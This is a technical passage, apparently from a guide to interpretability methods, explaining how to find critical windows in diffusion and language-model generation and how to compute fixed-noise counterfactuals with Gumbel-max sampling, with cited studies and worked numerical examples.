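A diffusion model has no first sentence to keep, because every denoising step changes the whole picture. To find out when a picture became a cat, an analyst can add noise to the finished picture and denoise it again. Researchers call this the forward-reverse experiment, since adding noise is the forward process of a diffusion model and removing it is the reverse process. It has five steps:

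1. Generate many images and keep those with the feature of interest.
2. Add random noise to each one, up to a chosen level, with the mixing formula used in training.
3. Denoise from there with the same model, prompt and settings.
4. Count how many of the new images still have the feature.
5. Repeat at other noise levels.

Suppose a model generates cats and dogs equally often, and a quarter of its cats are ginger. The analyst starts with 200 finished pictures of ginger cats. The counts below are invented:

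| Denoising steps undone, out of 100 | Still a cat | Still a ginger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 199 |
| 20 | 200 | 193 |
| 30 | 200 | 62 |
| 40 | 199 | 51 |
| 50 | 196 | 48 |
| 60 | 113 | 29 |
| 70 | 102 | 25 |
| 100 | 99 | 24 |

Undoing 50 steps leaves nearly all the images as cats, but undoing 60 leaves little more than the half expected by chance. Generation counts down from 100 steps remaining to none, so the model settles on cat or dog between 60 and 50 steps remaining. It settles on coat colour later, between 30 and 20. Each of these short spans is a critical window. With 200 images, the standard error near 50% is about seven images, too small for chance to explain either drop. The analyst could now test every step from 50 to 60 to narrow down the first window.

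### Restarting from a saved state

Another version of the experiment saves the intermediate states while the model generates an image, then restarts from one of them with new random numbers. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) compares this version with the forward-reverse experiment. With a deterministic sampler, restarting from a saved state always gives the same picture. The forward-reverse experiment still works because the added noise is random, and it can start from an image without a saved trajectory. However, the added noise can itself change the feature, so Li and Chen expect features to disappear at lower noise levels than they would with saved states.

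For text, the forward process cuts tokens off the end. This involves no randomness, so the two versions are identical, and both are equivalent to the resampling used to find forks in reasoning.

### Critical windows in image models

Li and Chen tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older text-to-image model, on 250 pictures of cars generated in 500 steps. They labelled the pictures with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. As the added noise increased from 480 to 490 steps, the share of pictures that kept the same background fell by 25%. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490 steps. Colour intensity changed less sharply, mostly between 450 and 470. The model therefore settles on background and size before colour intensity, and largely settles all three in the first tenth of the generation.

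They also generated 200 portraits from the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician" and added up to 100 steps of noise to each. Between 80 and 84 steps, the share that kept the same apparent gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50%. If the model produced 80% men, two independent portraits would still match in apparent gender 68% of the time, so a figure near 50% suggests a fairly even mix at that point.

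*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) also reports this coarse-to-fine order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, images settled on either a vehicle or an animal at about twice the noise level at which they settled on a particular kind of animal.

Researchers can check a window found this way by intervening in the generation process. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) did this with DiT-XL, a model that generates images of a requested class. The forward-reverse experiment had put the critical window between 0.2 and 0.7 on a time scale from 0 to 1. Supplying the class "golden retriever" only during that interval produced a recognisable golden retriever. Supplying it only outside the interval gave a much worse result, although the textures could still look plausible. Supplying the class for an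 interval of only 0.1 worked best at around 0.4. This is stronger evidence than the counts alone, because it shows that the class information has its main effect inside the window.

### Speciation and collapse

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) use methods from statistical physics to explain why a gradual process would settle a feature so suddenly. They measure time from the clean image, so a large $t$ means a lot of noise and generation runs from large $t$ down to 0. At time $t$, the forward process has multiplied the image by $e^{-t}$ and added noise with variance $1 - e^{-2t}$.

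Generation can be divided into three periods. Before the speciation time $t_S$, the state moves randomly and could end in any class. Between $t_S$ and the collapse time $t_C$, its class is settled, for example as pandas or seashores. After $t_C$, the state moves toward one particular training image and reproduces it.

The speciation time depends on the covariance of the training data. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. If the data fall into two very different classes, this is roughly the direction from one class to the other. By time $t$, the variance along it has shrunk to $\Lambda e^{-2t}$, and the noise has a variance close to 1. The noise hides the class once the two are about equal, which gives

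$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1, \qquad t_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \Lambda$$

For two Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $m$ and $-m$ with the squared length of $m$ equal to $d$, $\Lambda$ is approximately $d$ when $d$ is large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so $t_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 3072 \approx 4.0$. At that time, each centre is at a distance of 1 from the midpoint, which equals the standard deviation of the noise.

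Biroli and colleagues also calculate the probability that two copies of the same state, denoised with separate random numbers, end up in the same cluster. In this example, the probability is about 56% at $t = 5$, 78% at $t = 4$ and over 99% at $t = 3$. The width of this transition doesn't depend on the dimension, but $t_S$ grows with it, so the transition takes up a smaller fraction of the whole process in higher dimensions.

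To test the formula on photographs and handwritten digits, the researchers trained diffusion models on two classes from each of five image sets. They copied states at different times, finished generating an image from each copy, and identified the images' classes with a classifier that was more than 95% accurate. For all five sets, the probability that the two classes matched rose from 50% to nearly 100% around the predicted time. For CIFAR-10, $\Lambda$ was only 16.72, so the predicted time was 1.41, far from the 4.0 for artificial clusters of the same dimension. An analyst therefore has to calculate $\Lambda$ from the actual data. The formula gives only an approximate middle of the window, since setting $\Lambda e^{-2t}$ to exactly 1 is a convention.

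Collapse occurs if the network has learned its training set perfectly. Late in generation, the noise around each training image no longer overlaps with the noise around the others, and the state can only move towards one of them. For the Gaussian clusters, with $n$ training examples and variance $\sigma^2$ within each cluster, the collapse time satisfies

$$\bigl(e^{2t_C} - 1\bigr)\bigl(n^{2/d} - 1\bigr) = \sigma^2$$

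With $d = 3072$ and $\sigma = 1$, $t_C$ is about 2.4 for a million examples and still 2.0 for a million times as many, so more data alone would hardly prevent copying. Real models mostly avoid copying because they learn a smoother approximation. Biroli and colleagues had to train on sets of only 200 or 2,000 images to observe collapse.

### Bounds on the window

The physics calculation is precise for two clusters but not a rigorous proof. Li and Chen prove bounds for data made up of many groups, called a mixture. In the cat example, the starting group is ginger cats and the target group is all cats. Two times matter:

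- $T_{\text{lower}}$ is the point at which noise has made ginger cats nearly indistinguishable from cats in general.
- $T_{\text{upper}}$ is the last point at which noisy cats are still clearly distinguishable from noisy dogs.

If the analyst adds an amount of noise between these two, the new pictures will look like a random selection of the model's cats. In the invented table, that means undoing 40 or 50 steps.

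For Gaussian groups with equal spread, $T_{\text{lower}}$ depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance from the starting group to another part of the target group. $T_{\text{upper}}$ depends mainly on the logarithm of the smallest distance between the target group and the rest. Li and Chen illustrate this with four groups on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The two on the left are 200 apart, and the gap in the middle is 29,800. For a process that starts from one of the left groups, with an error setting of 0.1, their formulas give a range of about 7.6 to 8.2. Noise within that range mixes the two groups on the left without reaching those on the right.

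Their general theorem assumes that the denoiser is perfect and that each group is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that the group has a single peak and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The error bound gets worse as the dimension grows.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, remove the conditions on the shape of the data. Their theorem uses the total variation distance, the same measure of difference between distributions as in the supplier example. Choose a small number $\epsilon$ and an amount of noise $t$ that meets two conditions:

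- The distance between the noisy starting group and the noisy target group is at most $\epsilon$.
- The distance between the noisy target group and everything else is at least $1 - \epsilon^2$.

Let $p_{\text{start}}^{(t)}$ be the distribution of images obtained by adding noise $t$ to the starting group and denoising. Then

$$\text{TV}\bigl(p_{\text{start}}^{(t)},\; p_{\text{target}}\bigr) \le \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

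where $W$ is the total probability of everything outside the target group divided by the probability of the target group. Cats and dogs are equally common in the example, so $W = 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.085. The share of long-haired cats among the new pictures, or the share with any other feature, is then within 8.5 percentage points of the share among all the cats the model generates.

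The result follows because noisy images of ginger cats are almost the same as noisy images of cats in general, and applying the same denoiser to both cannot make them more different. Noisy cats are also rarely confused with noisy dogs, so denoising them nearly always gives cats.

The argument requires only that each noisier state depends on the one before it and that the noise works the same way for every group. Adding Gaussian noise to an image meets both conditions, and so does removing the last token of a text. Predicting the next token reverses that removal, so one theorem covers both diffusion and token-by-token generation. The theorem does not cover one-pass models such as GANs.

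For some groups, no amount of noise meets both conditions, so the theorem gives no information about them. It also doesn't guarantee a narrow window, but Li and colleagues show separately that windows are narrow in several simple cases, including two Gaussian clusters.

### Tests on language models

Li and colleagues tested the idea on text from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In a preliminary test, Llama filled in five blanks, choosing between two words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the first letters of each choice appeared. This agrees with the theory, but the format left almost nowhere else for a jump to occur.

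The main experiment used seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions from each. The researchers cut each response at several points, resampled the rest 100 times and measured the share of continuations that gave the original answer. They defined a critical window as a rise in this share of more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, critical windows occurred in 42.2% of responses from Llama, 30.2% from Phi and 16.6% from Qwen.

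Responses with a window were less accurate for every model and benchmark. The gap was 36 to 46 percentage points on MATH and ranged from 3 to 73 across all the benchmarks. A window's 50-point rise is possible only if the model would otherwise have given that answer less than half the time, which rules out easy questions that it nearly always gets right. The accuracy gap therefore doesn't show that the windows caused the errors. Comparing responses to the same question, with and without a window, would be a fairer test.

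### Discrete data and the noise schedule

Image pixels have continuous values, but many kinds of data consist of separate categories. Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, extend the theory of speciation and collapse to data made of two-valued variables, such as black and white pixels. Noise flips these values at random instead of adding a Gaussian number. If step $s$ has noise strength $\beta_s$, the signal remaining after $t$ steps is

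$$\Theta_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \beta_s)$$

and speciation occurs at roughly the step where $\Theta_t^2 \Lambda = 1$.

The researchers tested this on black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8. $\Lambda$ was 32.77, so the classes should separate when about 17% of the signal remains. The model had 500 steps, with noise strength rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which puts the separation at step 294. In a trained model, images of the two digits began to diverge at around that step. However, the researchers had told the model which digit to draw, so the test doesn't show when the model would have settled on a digit by itself.

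They also calculated how often two copies of the same state would end as the same digit. The curves for three pairs of digits crossed at the predicted time, but the calculation used the training data, not the trained network. A similar calculation for collapse used descriptive tags for 3,000 films, because the digit images are too similar for collapse to be visible. The real data therefore support the formulas well but provide only limited evidence about trained discrete models.

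The same formula shows how much a window's position depends on the noise schedule. With the same images and classes, a constant noise strength of 0.01 per step would give almost the same total noise over 500 steps, but the digits would separate at step 174 instead of 294. Analysts should therefore report a window's noise level as well as its step number, especially when comparing models.

*Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training* (2026) gives a simple example in which the data have only two possible values, $a$ and $-a$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Given a noisy value $x$, the probability that the original was $a$ is $1/(1 + e^{-2ax/\sigma^2})$. For $a = x = 1$, this is 56% at $\sigma = 3$, 88% at $\sigma = 1$ and 99.97% at $\sigma = 0.5$. With $a$ and $x$ fixed, the probability depends only on the noise level, not on how many steps the sampler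 takes to reach it.

Researchers may also be able to locate some windows without repeatedly denoising the same images. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) proposes a statistic for discrete models that compares a noisy state with the denoiser's estimate of the original. It measures how much their overlap differs from what completely random data would give. The statistic works only if the denoiser's estimates are accurate enough.

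### Text filled in out of order

A masked-diffusion language model can fill in words out of order, so the words it has written at a given step may not form the beginning of the text. The equivalent of resampling is to keep those words, wherever they are, and have the model complete the rest many times.

Such a text settles on an outcome earlier when more words reveal it. Li and colleagues analyse two fixed texts that differ in $h$ positions, with each word blanked out independently with probability $t$. The choice between them stays open only while all $h$ of those words are blank, which has probability $t^h$. If an approval letter and a rejection letter differ in 100 words, the choice is still open 37% of the time when 1% of the words are visible, but only 0.6% of the time when 5% are visible. If the letters differ only in "approved" and "declined", the choice is still open half the time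 when half the words are visible, so there is no narrow window in which it is made. A sampler that first fills in the words it is most confident about would probably leave a close decision like this until late.

Feature attribution can also be repeated at every denoising step to show which parts of the prompt supported the text at that stage. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt Integrated Gradients for this purpose. In the terms of an attribution contract, their method works as follows:

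- The score is based on the log-probabilities of the words the model has filled in so far.
- The partly finished text stays fixed.
- The baseline is the same text with the prompt blanked out.
- The features that can receive credit are the words of the prompt.

The path from the baseline to the real input runs through the activations of one chosen layer. The attributions add up to the change in score caused by adding the prompt. Repeating the calculation across layers and steps shows where and when each word mattered.

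Aswal and Hudelot applied the method to DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, using 64 denoising steps. In the main test, the model filled in the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. The table shows the average amount of attribution on the other four sentences, adjusted for the number of words filled in:

| Denoising step | Stories with at least one word to score | Attribution on the surrounding sentences |
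|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 102 |
| 15 | 880 | 77 |
| 31 | 990 | 62 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 59 |
| 63 | 1,000 | 64 |

Reliance on the context fell by about 40% and then rose slightly near the end. The early figures come from a minority of stories, so part of the fall may reflect which stories had words to score. The late rise is more reliable because it covers all 1,000 stories. Attribution was highest next to the gap on both sides, with slightly more on the sentences before the gap than on those after it.

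The amount of attribution on the context barely distinguished good sentences from bad ones. Aswal and Hudelot split the stories into two halves by how many words the generated sentence shared with the original. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen story from the better half has more attribution on its context than one from the worse half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.510 over all steps and ranged from 0.485 to 0.533 at individual steps.

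They also report that the correlation between context attribution and quality grew stronger over the steps. The AUC gives little support for this, since it stayed between 0.486 and 0.501 at the last seven steps they measured. Shared words are also a crude measure of quality, because a good sentence can use different words from the original.

When the score used the original sentence instead of the model's own words, the overall correlation between attribution and quality rose from 0.013 to 0.197, and it was already present at the first step. Aswal and Hudelot suggest that this is because, in the stories where the model scored well, the original sentence is closer to what it was already writing. An analyst who used the original sentence could easily mistake this similarity for evidence that the model used the context well.

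The method was more useful for ruling out explanations. On a task about whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the model said "Yes" too often. Attribution was centred at almost the same layer for both answers, so a difference in depth was unlikely to explain the bias. Simply recording the answer's probability at each step was more informative, and showed that "Yes" answers reached high probability earlier. On a task that required following a chain of facts, attribution favoured the correct chain about as much in wrong answers as in right ones. This suggests that the model's errors didn't come from relying on irrelevant facts. However, gradients measure sensitivity and don't prove what caused an answer, so Aswal and Hudelot recommend following up with interventions.

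### Where the procedure goes wrong

The result of a forward-reverse experiment depends on how the feature is identified. If a classifier is used, it should label the finished images. Running it on the intermediate states would avoid the repeated denoising, but an image can settle on its class long before the class is visible. In the two-cluster example, speciation occurs when the class shifts the state by 1 in a single direction, while the noise has a total length of about 55, so an ordinary classifier would detect only noise.

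Even then, labelling errors bias the counts, as they did for the loan letters. If the error rate is the same at every noise level, the drop looks smaller but the window stays in the right place. Errors that change with the noise level are worse because they can create a window where there is none. This would happen if pictures denoised from a medium level came out slightly blurry and the detector labelled blurry animals as dogs. Checking some pictures by hand on both sides of a drop would reveal this.

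Some features also lack clear categories. Li and Chen point out that adding noise to a picture of an orange car should produce red or yellow cars before purple ones. The window for "same colour" then depends on where the analyst draws the line between orange and red. Li and Chen's theorems don't apply to such gradual changes.

The theory also describes an ideal sampler. Biroli and colleagues assume that the network has learned its training data exactly, and Li and Chen assume perfect denoising. *Blink of an eye* avoids part of the problem by studying the distribution that the sampler produces, whether or not it matches the real data. This approach suits language models well, because a model that continues its own truncated text is sampling from its own probabilities. It suits image models less well, because their denoisers are approximate and a finished picture with added noise may differ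 from the states the model passes through when generating from scratch. Classifier-free guidance probably widens this gap, because it exaggerates the network's predictions.

The share of cats should match the share among newly generated pictures after the maximum amount of noise, and nearly every picture should keep its main features after very little noise. If either check fails, the positions of the windows between these two noise levels are doubtful.

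Even a reliable window shows only when a feature was settled. In the portraits of laboratory technicians, the apparent gender was largely settled within about four steps. Knowing this could help a developer who wants more varied portraits choose the steps at which to intervene. It doesn't show whether the word "technician" pushed the image towards a man or a woman, or which part of the network responded to the word. Sparse features of the network's activations can also show when a change happened, and they give the analyst something specific to alter.

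## Asking what would have been generated with the same random draw

An analyst can test the effect of one detail in a prompt by changing it and running the model again, but the second run also draws new random numbers. Suppose a prompt mentions a missed payment and the model rejects the application in 20% of runs. After a rejection, rerunning the same prompt would produce an approval 80% of the time, so an approval after removing the missed payment is weak evidence that the missed payment mattered.

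Comparing rates over many runs shows the effect of changing the prompt in general, and resampling also averages over the noise. To learn how the missed payment affected one particular letter, the analyst has to keep the sampling noise the same and change only the prompt. The result is a fixed-noise counterfactual, the output the model would have produced from the changed prompt with the same noise.

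### Interventions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between interventions and counterfactuals. Questions about interventions concern what generally happens after a change. Comparing rejection rates with and without the missed payment answers one of these. A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened, such as whether this letter would have been an approval if the prompt hadn't mentioned the missed payment.

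*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives a medical example. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for breast cancer scans, and a patient later dies. Scans are less likely to have saved a patient who died soon after the refusal than one who died years later, because her cancer was probably more aggressive. The average effect of scans is the same for both patients, but the timing of each death is evidence of how aggressive that patient's cancer was.

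A generated text gives partial information about the noise that produced it. Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer the noise from what happened, make the change, and work out the new outcome with the inferred noise. If the software saved the noise, the first step is unnecessary.

### The Gumbel-max construction

The procedure requires a sampler that keeps the noise separate from the model's probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one for studying medical treatment decisions, and researchers later applied it to language models. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, $g_i = -\log(-\log r_i)$. It adds the noise to the token's logit $u_i$ and picks the token with the highest total:

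$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(u_i + g_i)$$

This gives each token exactly its usual probability. The total for token $j$ is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{u_j - x})$. Token $i$ wins with a total of $x$ if all the other totals are below $x$. Multiplying these probabilities by the density of token $i$'s total and adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_i - x} \exp\Bigl(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{u_j}\Bigr)\,dx = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

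Suppose there are three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0 and noise 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3:

| Token | Original total | Total if the first logit rises by 0.3 | Total if it rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 2.4 | **2.6** |
| Second | **2.5** | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second token had a probability of only 24% but was chosen because its noise was high. Raising the first token's logit by 0.3 increases that token's probability from 67% to 73%, so a fresh draw would probably pick it. With the same noise, the second token is still chosen after an increase of 0.3, but an increase of 0.5 changes the choice to the first token.

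This follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose token $i$ was drawn, and a change moves the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. The outcome can switch to another token $j$ only if $j$ has become more probable relative to $i$, that is, if $p'_j/p_j > p'_i/p_i$. Gumbel-max has this property because the noise stays the same, so if $i$ was ahead of $j$, it stays ahead unless $j$'s log-probability rises relative to $i$'s.

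### Replaying saved noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this sampler into two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Ministral. They save the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it, because saving the noise itself would mean storing 25 million numbers for 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

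Reusing the original random seed isn't enough to give each sentence its original noise. If the analyst supplies an edited first sentence and asks for the rest, the software restarts at the beginning of the random sequence, so the second sentence gets the noise originally used for the first.

In one example, Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island but ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the wording diverged after a few words. With the noise saved from the original story, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story. The name therefore affected the ending for this noise, but it would take many stories to show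 whether Maeve usually gets happier endings than Lyra.

Chatzi and colleagues also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 chat prompts. The regenerated text was closer to the original with saved noise than with fresh noise, for both models and across a range of temperatures. This was also true with top-p sampling, although top-p sampling can break stability. Suppose the original output was "declined", and the change raises the probability of "approved" from 0.60 to 0.70, raises "declined" from 0.21 to 0.25 and lowers "deferred" from 0.19 to 0.05. "Declined" has gained relative to both alternatives, so under stability the same noise would produce it again. But with a top-p threshold of 0.7, "approved" now reaches the threshold by itself, and the software removes "declined".

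Replaying noise can also reveal differences that don't appear in group averages. The researchers had Llama 3 invent census records and kept the 114 fictional people who had an income. The median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed each person's sex and regenerated the later details with the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Each comparison involves the same fictional person, so differences in age between the groups cannot explain the result.

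### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

Often nobody has saved the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to draw noise that is consistent with a text:

1. Run the original model on the text and record the logits at each position.
2. For the token that appears there, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_j e^{u_j}$.
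3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, accepting only values below the first total.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.
5. Change the model or the prompt and generate again with this noise, using fresh noise for anything beyond the original length.

In the three-token example, the shift in step 2 is 2.41. If the draw gives 2.5, the second token's noise is 1.5, as before. Another draw would give different noise, so the answer is the probability that the second token still wins. Over all the noise consistent with its original win, that probability is 81% after the first logit rises by 0.3, and 70% after a rise of 0.5. With fresh noise, it would be only 20% and 17%.

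If nothing is changed, this procedure reproduces the original text exactly. Any difference therefore comes from the change, which makes the method useful for finding side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three ways of modifying GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, or LLaMA3-8B:

- Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's weights to replace one fact. The researchers moved the Louvre to Rome in one model and koalas to New Zealand in another.
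- Steering here pushes the model's activations towards honesty or from male to female biographies.
- Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of following instructions.

They generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens from the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences, which had little to do with any of these changes. With the same noise, the edited models' texts differed from the originals by 10 to 15%, measured by edit distance, and the other methods changed more. The paper's random examples, five for each modified model, show a similar pattern:

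| Change | Model | Continuations that changed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre edit | GPT2-XL | 1 |
| Koala edit | GPT2-XL | 1 |
| Gender steering | GPT2-XL | 5 |
| Gender steering | LLaMA3-8B | 5 |
| Honesty steering | LLaMA3-8B | 5 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8B | 5 |

The koala edit, for instance, changed a moth species' location from Mexico to Switzerland. The honesty-steered model seems to be built on the instruction-tuned version, so steering may not have caused all of its changes. Instruction tuning is also meant to change a model broadly, so it is less clear that its effects are side effects. One early change can alter the rest of a sentence, so edit distance doesn't show how strongly a modification affects each token.

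The researchers also tested 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. This could be a side effect, or it could follow from the new location, since a pope is a more likely founder in Rome.

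Recovered noise is less informative when the model poorly describes how the text was produced. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) used recovered noise to revise students' summaries while keeping them similar to the originals. Replaying the noise raised similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.31 to 0.56 with an ordinary model and from 0.38 to 0.80 with one trained on student writing. The ordinary model found the students' wording improbable, so much of the recovered noise was the model's error. The method also reduces the noise before replaying it, which makes it more useful for editing a text than for explaining it.

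### When the same token means something else

Replayed noise favours the original token at each position, which may make little sense once the texts diverge. If the new text has an extra word near the beginning, the noise at position 40 favours a word that suited position 40 of the old text.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for agents, which are models that choose actions. In its example, an agent meets a bear in the woods, can face it (1), hide (2) or run (3), and chooses 2. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion and option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the token noise makes option 2 more likely, although the agent's original choice was cautious.

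Their solution, abstract counterfactuals, is to infer noise for the meaning of the action instead of its tokens. The analyst first labels the observed action, here as cautious, and infers noise consistent with that label. The noise then gives a label $y'$ for the new situation $s'$. Finally, the method chooses an action $a'$ that fits the label, using the model's own probabilities:

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}$$

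Suppose the model gives the three lion options probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the new label is also "cautious", option 1 has a probability of 0.6 and option 3 has a probability of 0.4. The method needs only samples from the model, not access to the logits, but it needs many samples.

Pona and colleagues measured how often the most likely label changed between the original and the counterfactual:

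| Change and label | Model | Abstract | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender steering, profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| New last word in the prompt, emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| New last word in the prompt, emotion | Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

The advantage was smaller when a language model invented the labels, with rates of 12 to 41% for the abstract method and 38 to 67% for the token-level one. These results are expected because the method is designed to preserve the label and the test measures whether it did. Preserving the label can also hide a real effect. If gender steering makes the model write about different professions, an analyst looking for side effects would want to see that. Abstract counterfactuals are better suited to questions like what a cautious agent would have done in the new situation.

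### Different noise models, different answers

The main objection to all these methods is that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals. The sampler in the loan-letter example, which is simpler than Gumbel-max, gave each word a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 and drew one number. Reordering the words along the line doesn't change their probabilities, but it can change the counterfactual.

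Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, here called tokens A, B, C and D. A change moves their probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The original draw was B, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, A has no stretch and B covers 0 to 0.25. The original number now falls in the stretch of whichever token comes after B:

| Noise model | Counterfactual token |
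|---|---|
| Line in the order A, B, C, D | always C |
| Line in the order A, B, D, C | always D |
| Gumbel-max | B 77% of the time, D 23% |

All three give the same probabilities before and after the change, so no amount of generated text can show which one is right, a problem called non-identifiability. Counterfactual stability rules out the switch to C, which seems especially odd because C became less likely while B's probability stayed the same.

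Stability isn't enough to choose a noise model, though. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment that leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers that of a middle outcome from 30% to 20%, and raises that of the best outcome from 50% to 60%. Even if doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone, stability allows a patient who had the middle outcome without treatment to have had the bad one with it. Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max isn't the only stable noise model. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) proposes choosing a noise model by a measurable criterion, such as low variance in its estimates.

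Another option is to calculate the range of answers across every noise model that fits. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for systems that move between a fixed set of states. In a small example, Gumbel-max gives one outcome a counterfactual probability of 0.65, but the full range is 0 to 1. The range narrows to exactly 0.6 if we require stability and also require that an outcome that could have happened but didn't is no more likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh run.

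Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other noise models are possible, but defend Gumbel-max as simple, widely used and stable. They also give a mathematical argument based on Thurstone's model of human choice, in which every option gets a score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. Chatzi and colleagues found that Gumbel-max also kept texts closer to the originals than the line sampler did.

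The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish that a language model's sampler works this way. Unlike a patient's disease, the sampler is a program that someone can inspect. If it uses the line, the true counterfactual depends on the vocabulary's order, even if that order is arbitrary. If it uses Gumbel-max and saves the noise, as in the work of Chatzi and colleagues, its counterfactuals are correct for that system. They describe the model and sampler together, because another sampler with the same probabilities could give different counterfactuals. For texts from an unknown sampler, counterfactuals based on noise recovered with Gumbel-max depend on the assumption that the sampler works that way.

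Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to assume a particular noise model. If removing the missed payment lowers the rejection rate from 20% to 4%, at most 4 of every 20 rejections could remain, so at least 80% of the rejected letters would have been approvals under any noise model. But if a rewording raises the rate from 20% to 30%, anywhere from none to all of the original rejections could remain, so the analyst can't tell from the rates whether a particular rejected letter would still have been a rejection.

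The noise model doesn't affect the difference between two rates, but sharing noise can make that difference easier to measure. In the earlier comparison of 20% and 30% rejections, with 200 letters per prompt, the standard error was 4.3 percentage points. If the two prompts share noise and every original rejection remains a rejection, it falls to 2.1 points. This is the best case, because the benefit shrinks when letters diverge. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing noise between different language models gave the same benchmark conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. But when another model judged pairs of answers, sharing noise changed the win rates. A win rate depends on which answers are paired, so analysts should say whether the models shared noise.

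### Images from the same starting noise

For images, the analyst can change only the prompt and keep the starting noise, model, number of steps and guidance weight the same. With a deterministic diffusion sampler, the starting noise is the only randomness that has to be saved.

An analyst could apply this to the portraits of laboratory technicians by generating 200 pairs, using the same starting noise for "laboratory technician" and "person" in each pair. Suppose that changing "person" to "laboratory technician" turns 40 apparent women into apparent men and 10 apparent men into apparent women. The change in wording then raises the share of apparent men by 15 percentage points, and the 50 pairs that changed are good candidates for closer study. A single pair would show only the effect for one starting point.

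If a sampler adds noise at every step, the analyst has to save the noise from each step as well as the starting noise, and replay it in the same order. A random seed can replace the saved noise only if both runs make the same draws in the same order. Changing the number of steps or the image size usually changes the draws. If only the starting noise is the same, some of the difference between the two images comes from the later draws. The analyst can measure how much by running the original prompt several times from that starting noise, with fresh noise at the later steps.

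## Following internal features along the denoising trajectory

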